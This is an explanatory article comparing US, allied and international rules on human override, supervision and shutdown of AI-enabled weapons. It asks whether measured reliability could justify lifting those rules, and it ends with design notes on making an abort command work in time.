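# Human override and shutdown requirements for military AI, and the reliability threshold for lifting them

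## What human override and shutdown mean for military AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, to rank them and, in some weapons, to attack them. Human override and shutdown requirements are rules that a person must be able to stop such a system, or change what it is doing, while it operates. Defence ministries put these rules into policy, and legislators propose them in bills. One reason for the rules is that the system may mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and a person who is watching might notice. If such errors were the only reason, the need for a person would depend on how often the system makes them, and a good enough system might not need one.

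An invented weapon helps distinguish the terms. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose one searches a square 10 km on each side for armoured vehicles, for up to 30 minutes, with a radio link to one operator. Suppose also that without supervision, 20 of every 1,000 engagements are wrong, meaning that force is used against a person or object that the operator did not intend to attack or could not lawfully attack. All of these figures are illustrative.

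### Approval, supervision and shutdown

A demand for "human control" over this munition could mean any of three things, and people often run them together.

Prior approval requires a person to authorise each engagement before it happens. For example, a loitering munition finds a vehicle, sends the operator a picture over a data link and keeps circling until the operator answers. If the operator does nothing, the munition does not attack.

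Live supervision requires a person to watch the system while it operates and be able to stop an engagement. The munition can begin its attack without the operator's approval. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off and does not respond, the attack goes ahead, whereas under prior approval it would be blocked. The exception is a munition programmed to break off when it loses contact (its "lost-link behaviour").

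Shutdown capability is a working means of disabling the system. For the munition, this might be a radio command that makes the warhead safe and brings the aircraft down. A force could have this capability even with no operator monitoring the munition.

A person overrides a military AI system by stopping or changing what it is doing during an operation. For example, an operator who calls a munition off a farm tractor but lets it keep searching has overridden it without shutting it down.

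Existing weapons can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A pilot who picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a homing missile at it has given prior approval, but if the missile cannot be recalled, nobody can supervise or disable it after launch. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes a hypothetical air-to-air missile that turns on its seeker after launch and finds its own target with a computer-vision algorithm. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has fired the missile, but no one can overrule it after that. Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, counts those two decisions as sufficient human judgment. They do not amount to prior approval in the sense above, because neither person has authorised an attack on the particular aircraft that the missile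 hits.

The Phalanx gun has roughly the opposite profile. The US Navy has used it since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft at close range. Horowitz explains that a person normally controls it directly, but when more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. Nobody then approves each shot. Formally, the operator can still intervene, since the exemption from extra review that Horowitz says applies to Phalanx covers only weapons whose operators can end an engagement. But the operator turned on the automatic mode because there were too many threats to follow, so they could realistically stop the whole gun but probably could not check each engagement.

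### "In", "on" and "out of" the loop

Public debate mostly uses a different vocabulary, in which the "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, gives the usual definitions. A system with a human in the loop applies force only after a person authorises it. A system with a human on the loop needs no authorisation, but a person supervises it and can override it. A system with a human out of the loop applies force without human authorisation, supervision or intervention.

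These phrases match fairly well the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explicitly links the phrases to those categories.

| Phrase | What the person does | Requirement | Type of weapon in Directive 3000.09 |
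|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Authorises each engagement | Prior approval | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop an engagement | Live supervision | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | Neither | None | Autonomous, without supervision |

The table has no row for shutdown capability because the "loop" terms don't cover it. An out-of-the-loop weapon, for example, may or may not have an off switch.

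The terms differ in other ways too. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), pointed out that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons under human supervision. Two people can therefore argue about "autonomous weapons" when one has in mind a gun with an operator beside it and the other a drone with no operator. Human Rights Watch's own 2012 term, "fully autonomous weapon", covered out-of-the-loop weapons and only those on-the-loop weapons whose human supervision is so limited that it hardly counts. Applying that term requires judging how well the supervision works, which nobody can determine from a design document.

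Horowitz would drop the loop phrases. He notes that the directive's drafters deliberately left out "human in the loop". The policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before launch. He argues that the loop phrases suggest continuous oversight, which even ordinary guided weapons lack. He has a stake in this, since he thinks misreadings of the policy are slowing the adoption of weapons he wants the United States to have, but his point about the wording holds regardless. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report of June 2026, quotes a Defense Department official who described the same directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The two accounts can be reconciled if the loop includes the commander who ordered the mission, but then every weapon would have a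 human in the loop and the phrase would exclude nothing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### What there is to switch off

The kind of system matters as much as the kind of control, because "switching it off" is a different act for each.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or specific target groups that a person has already selected. The AIM-120, an air-to-air missile in US service, is one example. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09, includes "fire and forget" missiles in this class if crews use them in ways that make it likely the seeker will find only the chosen targets. Unless its designers built in a recall signal, the crew's last chance to stop such a missile is before launch.

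An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Phalanx ship-mounted gun is one example when in automatic mode. Taking it out of that mode makes it harmless, but during an attack the ship loses its fastest defence. The Cipher Brief article makes the same point about Octopus, a Ukrainian drone that intercepts Russian drones without a person approving each interception. In a mass attack, it argues, waiting for approvals could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Shutting down a loitering munition poses a different problem, because it is in the air with a live warhead and has to come down somewhere.

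The invented munition is an autonomous weapon because the operator has told it to look for armoured vehicles, and under the directive a general class of targets is not a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks would count as one, but a model of tank would not. Giving the operator an abort button makes the munition an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which is still in the autonomous class. If the operator picked each vehicle from the pictures the munition sends back, it would be operating as a semi-autonomous weapon. A force can therefore move a weapon from one class to the other by changing a software setting, with no visible change to the hardware.

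A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but does not apply force itself. Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses video from drones and cameras and, according to The Cipher Brief, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and allocate the munitions. At the full rate, one reviewer working day and night would have about 50 seconds for each target. Switching off such software is easy but may achieve little, because recommendations that people have already accepted stay in place. If the software has been mislabelling ambulances since the morning, someone has to trace every target it suggested and withdraw the orders that followed.

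The boundary between this last class and weapons proper is disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that software which selects targets and directs munitions should itself count as an autonomous weapon. They reason that the directive's test concerns what the human does, whatever the system is made of, and that software can "select and engage" as well as a drone can. They concede that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, is currently a tool for intelligence and targeting and falls well short of running a battle. The terms are hard to apply consistently even within the paper, which calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" immediately after stating that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

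CSIS wants software that lets one service's reconnaissance aircraft cue another service's loitering munition if that munition is closer to the target. In such a network, if an operator disables a munition because it is heading for the wrong vehicle, the software may assign another munition to the same vehicle. A shutdown would therefore have to cancel the target assignment as well as disable the munition.

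### Reliable and controllable are separate properties

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, sets policy for AI in US national security and defines the properties such systems should have. Reliability is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the designers did not intend. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results, and to take corrective action as needed. The memorandum also lists steerability, which concerns shaping a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives.

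Reliability is how often the machine acts correctly when left alone, and controllability is how well people can monitor it and intervene. Suppose that engineers improve the invented munition until only 1 engagement in 1,000 is wrong, and then remove its radio. The munition is now far more reliable but uncontrollable, because the operator cannot stop a wrong engagement or even find out that one is happening. If the engineers instead leave the error rate at 20 in 1,000 and give the operator an excellent link, a clear picture and an abort command that works every time, the munition is controllable but still unreliable. The operator may catch some of its mistakes before they end in a strike, but the machine picks wrong targets as often as it did before.

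Controllability requires that an operator can both monitor a system and correct it, and a system can allow one without the other. An operator may be able to watch a munition's video but have no abort command, or have an abort command but no video to show when to use it. It also matters who holds the controls. The memorandum seeks to prevent vendors and adversaries from being able to disable these systems, so by control it means government control.

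A reliability figure carries over to new conditions only as far as the system is robust. Reliability is defined "under given conditions", so a rate of 20 in 1,000 measured over open desert describes performance only over open desert. The same munition could do much worse in a town with civilian lorries on the roads and an enemy laying decoys. An override is partly meant for such cases, but the enemy may also be jamming the radio link. Reliability and controllability would then fail together, just when the operator most needs one to make up for the other.

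### At what error rate should the requirement end?

If human control is required because the machine errs, the requirement should end at some error rate. Hardly anyone would use the hypothetical munition unsupervised if it made 20 wrong engagements in 1,000 and a person could catch most of them. At 1 in a million, many people would find it hard to say why an operator was needed. A rule based on machine error should state the rate, somewhere between these two, at which it stops applying. US policy refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" but gives no number.

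A numerical threshold would have to specify what it measures. The munition's error rate is the share of its engagements that are wrong, so it excludes flights in which the munition finds nothing and returns, as well as flights in which it passes over a real tank without attacking. Passing over the tank is a reliability failure, since the munition did not perform as required, but it harms no bystander. A manufacturer could lower the error rate by making the munition less likely to attack. The glossary to Directive 3000.09 guards against the extreme case, in which a weapon minimizes risk by never engaging anything.

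The reliability threshold may also differ between requirements. Prior approval is the most demanding requirement for the hypothetical munition because it needs a working link and an attentive operator at every engagement, and it gives the target time to drive away. A shutdown command is much less demanding and is useful mainly against faults that testing did not reveal, which a measured error rate does not include. Someone could reasonably accept 1 wrong engagement in 1,000 as grounds for ending prior approval but still refuse, on the same evidence, to remove the shutdown command.

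## What current rules and bills require

None of the main texts on military autonomy states an error rate below which prior approval, live supervision or the shutdown command may end. They require that people be able to stop a weapon, with some exceptions. One US bill comes close to a threshold by exempting unmonitored weapons that officials judge "safer and more reliable" than supervised ones, but it gives no number. The texts differ on who must be able to stop the weapon and when, which weapons are exempt, and whether good test results loosen the requirement.

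### What is in force and what is still a draft

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 is the latest public US rule. It is internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive its senior review in cases of urgent military need. One of the five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020, "governable", commits it to keeping the ability to disengage or deactivate any deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 prioritizes speed. It orders faster fielding and directs the department to buy AI under contracts that allow "any lawful use", but it left the directive in place.

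NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No updated text appears to be public as of early December 2026. The memorandum specifies little about the new version except that it should be consistent with the memorandum's policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also provides for a classified annex, so part of the US rule may stay secret.

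In Congress, three bills that Democratic senators introduced in June 2026 would put override duties into law. Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) on 4 June. On 8 June, Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act, S. 4697), and Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*.

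The Coons-Reed text has advanced furthest. The Senate Armed Services Committee, where Reed is the senior Democrat, finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft's section on autonomous weapons largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial portions of Kelly's. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the measure to the AI company Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9. The committee sent it to the full Senate on 15 June as the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

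The House version requires less. It orders the Pentagon to update its policy on AI and autonomous weapons, while the Senate committee's version would write the duties into law, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The House passed its bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate tried to open debate on its own bill on 14 July but failed, 50 to 46, with Democrats objecting to military action involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost.

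No compromise text appears to be public as of early December. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*, so if the bills lapse, the party that wrote all three would control the drafting.

| Text | Who must be able to stop the weapon | When | Main exceptions | Do good test results relax the duty? |
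|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Trained operators | If the weapon cannot finish within its set time and area, it must stop or ask | Supervised defence against fast attacks skips senior review | No, but they help a weapon win approval |
| Kelly bill | Commanders or operators | During the mission, "when appropriate given system design" | Supervised interceptors | No |
| HALO Act | Trained operators, under a named commander | During operation, with extra limits if the radio link fails | Fast defensive systems unlikely to hurt anyone | No |
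| Coons-Reed bill | Human operators | When a deployed system shows unintended or illegal behaviour | Ten categories, including supervised defence | Yes, in one exception |

### Who must be able to stop the weapon

Directive 3000.09 requires an interface that gives trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. Kelly's bill requires that "commanders or operators" be able to intervene. For the hypothetical loitering munition, an abort command held only at brigade headquarters would seem to satisfy that clause, even if the operator watching the video had no such command. A separate clause requires that operators have enough information to "exercise functional control", which suggests that Kelly wants the same people to have both the information and the ability to intervene, but the bill does not explicitly require this.

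The HALO Act would require that trained operators have clear procedures to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". Separately, a "designated commander" must exercise ultimate discretion, judgment and control over the use of force, and must be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed. The bill defines that commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the system, which, taken literally, could mean a four-star general.

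Schiff presumably wants one identifiable person to answer for what the weapon does. But the same officer must carry out an "independent review and analysis" before the system attacks previously unauthorised targets or operates over a materially larger area. A general is unlikely to finish that review within the munition's 30-minute flight. The designated commander could avoid this problem if allowed to delegate the review to an officer on duty while remaining accountable for it.

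The Coons-Reed bill repeats the 2020 "governable" principle almost word for word, with two useful changes. The 2020 wording does not specify who must disable the system, so monitoring software could satisfy it. The bill requires that human operators "retain a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate" the system. It also extends the duty to cover illegal as well as unintended behaviour, so unlike the principle, it would apply if a weapon carried out an unlawful attack exactly as its commander intended.

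In NSPM-11, the White House requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. They must also be unable to materially modify such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether approval would also permit a vendor to disable a system.

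The effect of this vendor clause depends on where the software runs. The invented munition carries its image-recognition software on board and has no radio link to its manufacturer, so the manufacturer already lacks the prohibited capability. If a targeting program runs on a vendor's own servers, the vendor would still be technically able to cut the service even if a contract forbade it. Because the clause prohibits the capability itself, strict compliance would require the government to run the software on machines it controls.

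As far as the law permits, agency heads must order their agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant limited exceptions of up to a year when national security requires it.

This clause is defensible, since a force should not lose its targeting software mid-operation because a supplier objects to the operation. But it can also delay safety fixes. If a vendor discovers that its latest version labels ambulances as troop carriers, the fastest remedy is to withdraw that version everywhere at once, and the vendor would need the government's agreement first. The clause also does not ensure that the military itself has a working shutdown command, which has to come from the memorandum's general requirement that systems be "controllable".

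### When the stop must work

The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not specify when a person must be able to act. The Arms Control Association points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Horowitz interprets it as allowing a commander to exercise that judgment before launch.

The Coons-Reed bill defines two "levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2 is for those that pose moderate or high risk. Both levels describe the weapon's danger rather than anything a person must do, and the bill does not attach different duties to them. Someone writing a requirement from the bill could classify a munition as Level 2 and still not know whether an operator has to watch it.

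Directive 3000.09 is firmer about limits of time and area. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The invented munition would have to break off after 30 minutes, or if it drifted outside its 10 km square, unless the operator told it to continue. This requires no radio link, but it would not stop a wrong engagement in the twelfth minute inside the square. The directive allows an autonomous weapon to attack unsupervised within its limits if senior officials have approved the weapon.

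Coons and Reed include this rule in their bill but change it, apparently by accident. The directive requires a weapon to stop or ask when it turns out to be unable to keep within its limits, while the bill applies that duty to a weapon "not designed" to keep within them. A munition designed for a 30-minute flight would satisfy the bill's review clause, which does not cover what the munition must do if a strong headwind leaves it still searching after 31 minutes. The HALO Act is stricter than the directive because it limits the weapon to a designated set of targets as well as a time and area, and requires a weapon that cannot comply to stop until people have evaluated the problem.

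Kelly's bill is the only one of the three to require explicitly that commanders or operators be able to stop the use of force "during mission execution". All its design requirements, including this one, apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". Three of them also apply only "when appropriate given system design": allowing operators to supervise, giving people a means to intervene or terminate, and providing manual control when an enemy jams or deceives the system.

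The second qualifier makes sense for missiles that reach their target within seconds, because a recall link would add cost and a route for enemy interference without giving anyone time to use it. As drafted, though, it lets a weapon's design determine whether the requirement applies, when the requirement is supposed to shape the design. If the makers of the invented munition left out its radio to save weight, nobody could supervise it, and the makers could argue that supervision was not "appropriate given system design". The bill names no official to judge that argument and gives no criteria, such as flight time. A narrower exception might cover only weapons whose flight is too short for a person to act, and require the developer to show that it is.

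The manual-control requirement may also be impossible to meet when an enemy jams an uncrewed munition's radio link, because the operator controls the munition through that link. For such weapons, the qualifier probably removes the requirement. The duties to provide information on the weapon's status and to keep records are firmer, because only the general "practicable" limit applies to them. That limit also applies, awkwardly, to the clause on operating within the law, although the law of armed conflict binds US forces regardless of the bill.

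In a short news summary, the Arms Control Association lists much the same requirements in the Senate committee's defence bill as in Kelly's, but mentions no qualifiers. The committee may have removed them, which would make its bill considerably stronger than Kelly's, or the summary may have omitted them.

The Coons-Reed bill requires operators to have a way to deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended or illegal behavior". Because this capability must exist before the misbehaviour starts, the bill in effect requires a permanent means of shutdown. It is less clear about whether someone must always be watching. Its policy statement calls for "continuous and rigorous human oversight", but the duty it imposes is to "consistently monitor" deployed weapons. An operator who checked eight munitions in turn might be monitoring each one consistently but not continuously.

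### When the link is lost

Of the three bills, only Schiff's HALO Act has a specific rule for lost communications. The 2012 version of the directive already barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking new targets after losing contact with the operator, and the HALO Act would extend that rule to autonomous weapons. When communications degrade or fail, the system must not select and engage individual targets, specific target groups, or general classes or types of target "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

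Suppose the operator tells the hypothetical munition to look for armoured vehicles and the link then fails. On a strict reading of the bill, the munition may not attack, because nobody has selected an individual vehicle. On a looser reading it may, because the operator has selected a class of targets. The bill mentions classes separately, which supports the looser reading, since the strict one would make those words nearly redundant. But the looser reading would defeat much of the rule's purpose, because almost every autonomous weapon receives some class of target before launch. If Schiff intends the strict reading, he could delete the reference to classes and types.

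### Which weapons escape

Directive 3000.09 mostly grants exemptions from senior review rather than from the duty to keep an override. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against sudden or mass attacks can skip the review if their targets are materiel, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones, but they must still follow the directive's design rules. This exemption covers the Phalanx gun.

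The HALO Act reproduces these review exemptions but narrows one of them. A defensive weapon whose engagement zone includes a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure needs the full review, to show that it can tell military targets from civilians in a crowded setting.

HALO also exempts some weapons from the design duties where there is too little time for a person to authorise each interception, provided that death or serious injury "to any person" is not a reasonably foreseeable consequence. "Any person" includes enemies, so a gun that shoots down missiles could qualify, but not when it fires at a crewed aircraft. The clause lists two kinds of exempt system: those used exclusively to defend against incoming munitions, and "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff almost certainly means defences against drones, but read literally, the words could exempt the drones themselves.

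The exceptions in the Coons-Reed bill go further than the directive's because they lift the bill's policy, duties and review together. This makes little practical difference for supervised defensive weapons, since the bill's definition of an operator-supervised weapon already requires a design that lets operators override it. But the exception for these weapons is also wider because it doesn't require them to protect a crewed platform or an occupied base. Any supervised weapon that intercepts time-critical or mass attacks by engaging materiel targets would qualify, wherever it was.

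Kelly's bill has no comparable list, only a clause stating that the bill does not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats "where human supervision remains part of the operational design".

Officials can also make exceptions case by case. The Coons-Reed bill would let a Pentagon under secretary "temporarily" waive an updated legal review for longer than a year during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The Institute for Law & AI lists an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy" among the notable provisions of the previous year's defence act.

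### Whether good test results relax the duty

Directive 3000.09 requires senior approval for autonomous weapons outside its exempt categories. Reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions and that its makers have minimised the probability and consequences of failure. Strong test results therefore make an unsupervised weapon more likely to be approved, though they do not change what its design must allow afterwards. The officials are applying a kind of threshold, but the directive does not give a number, so outsiders cannot tell where the threshold lies or whether two weapons faced the same one.

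Kelly's bill would add a certification requirement for any autonomous weapon "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision". The Pentagon could not field such a weapon until its independent weapons tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), had certified it. DOT&E would have to certify that the weapon allows "ultimate human responsibility" and that testing had verified secure, safe and reliable operation to "the reliability standards of the Department for weapon systems". The review would have to include an independent team that tries to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon. Significant software updates and changes in the operating environment would require retesting.

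The responsibility condition is hard to reconcile with the weapons it covers, because a weapon meant to run unsupervised must still be one that a person can supervise. Kelly defines ultimate human responsibility to include being able "to supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Some weapons can meet both requirements. A person can abort the invented munition while its radio link works, and if it is designed to keep hunting when the link is lost, it can also work alone. DOT&E could certify it on the basis that a person can stop it whenever the link is up.

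The definition is ambiguous about weapons with no link. After the words about terminating force, it continues "thereby guaranteeing human responsibility when appropriate given system design". If "when appropriate given system design" qualifies only the guarantee, the ability to terminate force is unconditional and DOT&E can never certify a weapon without a link. If it qualifies the whole clause, as the bill's design requirements suggest, such a weapon can pass because its design rules out intervention. DOT&E would have to choose between a ban on these weapons and a condition that any of them can meet.

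The reliability condition includes no figure, and a suitable one probably doesn't exist elsewhere. The Pentagon generally sets reliability requirements weapon by weapon, and for a munition these largely concern whether it launches, flies and detonates as designed. As an illustration, the hypothetical munition could do all of that on 98 flights in 100 and still make 20 wrong engagements in every 1,000, because hitting a bus by mistake is not a mechanical failure.

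Kelly's bill would require DOT&E to publish benchmarks for reliability, robustness, security and human-machine team performance within 18 months of enactment, but its certification clause doesn't refer to them. A drafter could fix this by tying the certificate to those benchmarks and requiring a separate benchmark for wrong engagements.

Kelly's bill requires DOT&E to certify both conditions, so reliability cannot substitute for human responsibility. Even a munition that made one wrong engagement in a million would have to meet the responsibility condition, whose meaning is still unsettled. The HALO Act also does not relax its duties for weapons that perform well. It requires extensive testing and continuous monitoring, but a weapon that passes every test still needs procedures for operators to terminate and disable it.

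The Coons-Reed bill takes the opposite approach in the last of its ten exceptions, which covers a weapon that no human operator continuously monitors. The defense secretary must complete the bill's review of the weapon and determine that it is "safer and more reliable for the intended use" than alternative systems that have passed the review for that use and have continuous human supervision. The secretary must then notify the congressional defense committees, and the exception takes effect if none of them objects within 30 days.

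The standard is relative, so the result depends on what the weapon is compared with. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that an older supervised munition makes 30 wrong engagements in 1,000, while the invented munition makes 20 when left alone. The invented munition could then qualify for the exemption. But if an operator watching it would stop half of its errors, leaving 10, removing the operator would double its wrong engagements. "Alternative systems" most naturally means other weapons, so the secretary could use the comparison with the older munition, which is easier to pass. Comparing the same weapon with and without its operator is the better test for lifting supervision, but the bill does not clearly require it.

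The exception also leaves out most of what a threshold needs. It does not specify which kind of failure to count, and "safer" might mean safer for civilians or for the force using the weapon. It refers to "the intended use" but does not require tests of both weapons against the same targets, in the same weather and under the same jamming. It sets no required level of confidence in the result. If no supervised alternative has passed the review, it is unclear whether the unmonitored weapon meets the safety comparison by default or cannot meet it at all.

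The exception lifts the whole list of duties for a weapon that qualifies, including the duties to have an operator and to keep a means of deactivation. Evidence that a weapon picks its targets well is a reason to relax supervision, but it is a poor reason to remove the shutdown command.

The exemption would seem to end DOT&E's testing duty as well, because that duty covers only systems subject to the policy. A software update could then change the behaviour that qualified the weapon for the exemption without triggering a new test under the bill. The separate prohibition on lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment" would still apply, because the exemption does not cover it. The drafters could keep the other requirements by limiting the exemption to the duty of continuous monitoring.

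A court might strike down the committees' power to object. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one house of Congress block an executive decision, and a veto by a single committee is open to the same challenge. If a court removed only the veto, the Pentagon would just have to give notice and wait.

It is unclear whether this exception survived in the Senate's defense bill. The Arms Control Association describes a framework that requires supervision and a means of termination, and does not mention an exemption for weapons judged more reliable. The committee also adopted much of Kelly's bill, which has no such exception. If the exception did survive, Congress would be close to accepting that measured reliability can replace human control, and would leave the defense secretary to decide how to measure reliability.

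### Outside the United States

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, closely resemble the Pentagon's. The governability principle calls for appropriate human-machine interaction, the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the ability to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour. It does not specify who takes those steps or how quickly. Reliability is a separate principle, and the text has no provision for offsetting weakness in one with a strong record on the other.

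British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, deals mainly with how the ministry governs such systems, including which senior officers answer for the risks. "Context-appropriate" has the same weakness as "appropriate levels of human judgment", because somebody has to decide what each context requires. It could mean an operator who can abort the attack, or a commander who set the limits before launch.

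China gives the off switch a more central place. In a 2022 paper for the UN weapons talks it listed five characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point in the task;
- nobody can terminate them once they start;
- they kill indiscriminately;
- they learn and expand their capabilities beyond human expectations.

Under the usual reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to qualify, so very few would, and adding a working shutdown command would exclude any weapon. With such a command, the hypothetical munition would be excluded even if it made 20 wrong engagements in 1,000 and nobody was monitoring it. The same paper describes "acceptable" autonomous weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. This is a stricter timing requirement than most of the US texts contain, but the paper does not explain how it would apply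 to a missile already in flight or a jammed drone. Weapons that fit neither description have no clear status.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and any that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area, duration and scale, use only in places without civilians, and human supervisors who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Test results might exempt a weapon from the first ban by showing that its effects are predictable, but they could not lift the ban on targeting people or the need for supervision. The tank-hunting munition might therefore be permissible in an empty desert with an operator supervising it, but not in a town, however well it tested.

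States have not yet agreed on anything as specific in their talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In 2023 the convention's expert group agreed that, when necessary, states should limit the targets of autonomous weapons and the duration, area and scale of their operations, and should train their operators. That text did not require a shutdown capability. The negotiating draft has since used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves open much the same decision as the British wording.

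The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for the two bans. It also noted that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations.

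That majority carries less weight under the convention because its 128 parties decide by consensus. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. An instrument could emerge by 2028, but the experts could still recommend that it not be binding.

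## Building an override that works in time

An abort button is useful only if the operator can press it before the weapon hits. The US directive and bills call for a way to stop a weapon, but none of them specifies how quickly it must work. An engineer has to work out the time limit from the length of the attack, the delay in the radio link and the operator's reaction time.

### The time budget

For the loitering munition, timing starts at lock-on, when it settles on a target and begins its dive. The video takes 0.5 s to reach the operator, who needs 4 s to recognise that the target is wrong and 3 s to decide to abort. The command takes another 0.5 s to reach the munition. These illustrative figures add up to 8 s.

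If the munition locks on 12 s before impact, the command arrives with 4 s to spare, but if it locks on only 6 s before, it hits while the operator is still deciding how to respond to the mistake.

The munition needs some of the spare time to respond. If the command arrived with 4 s left, a munition travelling at an assumed 40 m per second would be 160 m from the target, probably far enough to steer away. With only 1 s left, it would be 40 m away and might come down beside the people the operator was trying to protect. The stop command should therefore disarm the warhead before steering the munition away, since disarming can be almost instant.

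A faster radio would help very little, because the operator accounts for 7 of the 8 s and halving both link delays would save only half a second. A close-up still sent by the munition at lock-on, labelled with the software's identification of the target, would probably help more because it would give the operator one specific claim to check. The HALO Act in the U.S. Senate would require systems to give operators timely feedback on the quality of the data they rely on. A warning that the camera image was poor could save a second or two. A standing order to abort when in doubt would shorten the 3 s decision.

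The designer can also extend the attack. Locking on at 480 m instead of 240 m lengthens it from 6 s to 12 s, but the target looks smaller at that distance, so the software may make more mistakes for the operator to catch. Another option is to lock on at 240 m and circle for 6 s before diving, but this gives the target time to reach cover.

The time operators need also varies from person to person and from hour to hour, which a single figure of eight seconds doesn't capture. If the average operator takes 8 s and the attack lasts 9 s, a large share of stops will arrive too late. For the override to work reliably, the attack has to last longer than nearly all operators need under realistic workload, and they have to notice the error.

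No such budget is possible for some weapons. According to The Cipher Brief, interceptors such as Ukraine's Octopus fire within fractions of a second under rules set in advance. The operator controls the automatic mode rather than each interception, as with the Phalanx gun, so a requirement should probably specify how quickly the operator must be able to switch that mode off.

### The stop channel

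If the stop command passes through the computer that recognises targets, a crash in that computer can block it. A safer design gives the command its own receiver, battery and simple circuit, wired directly to the part that arms the warhead. Testers can check that the circuit works independently by freezing the main computer in flight and then sending the stop command.

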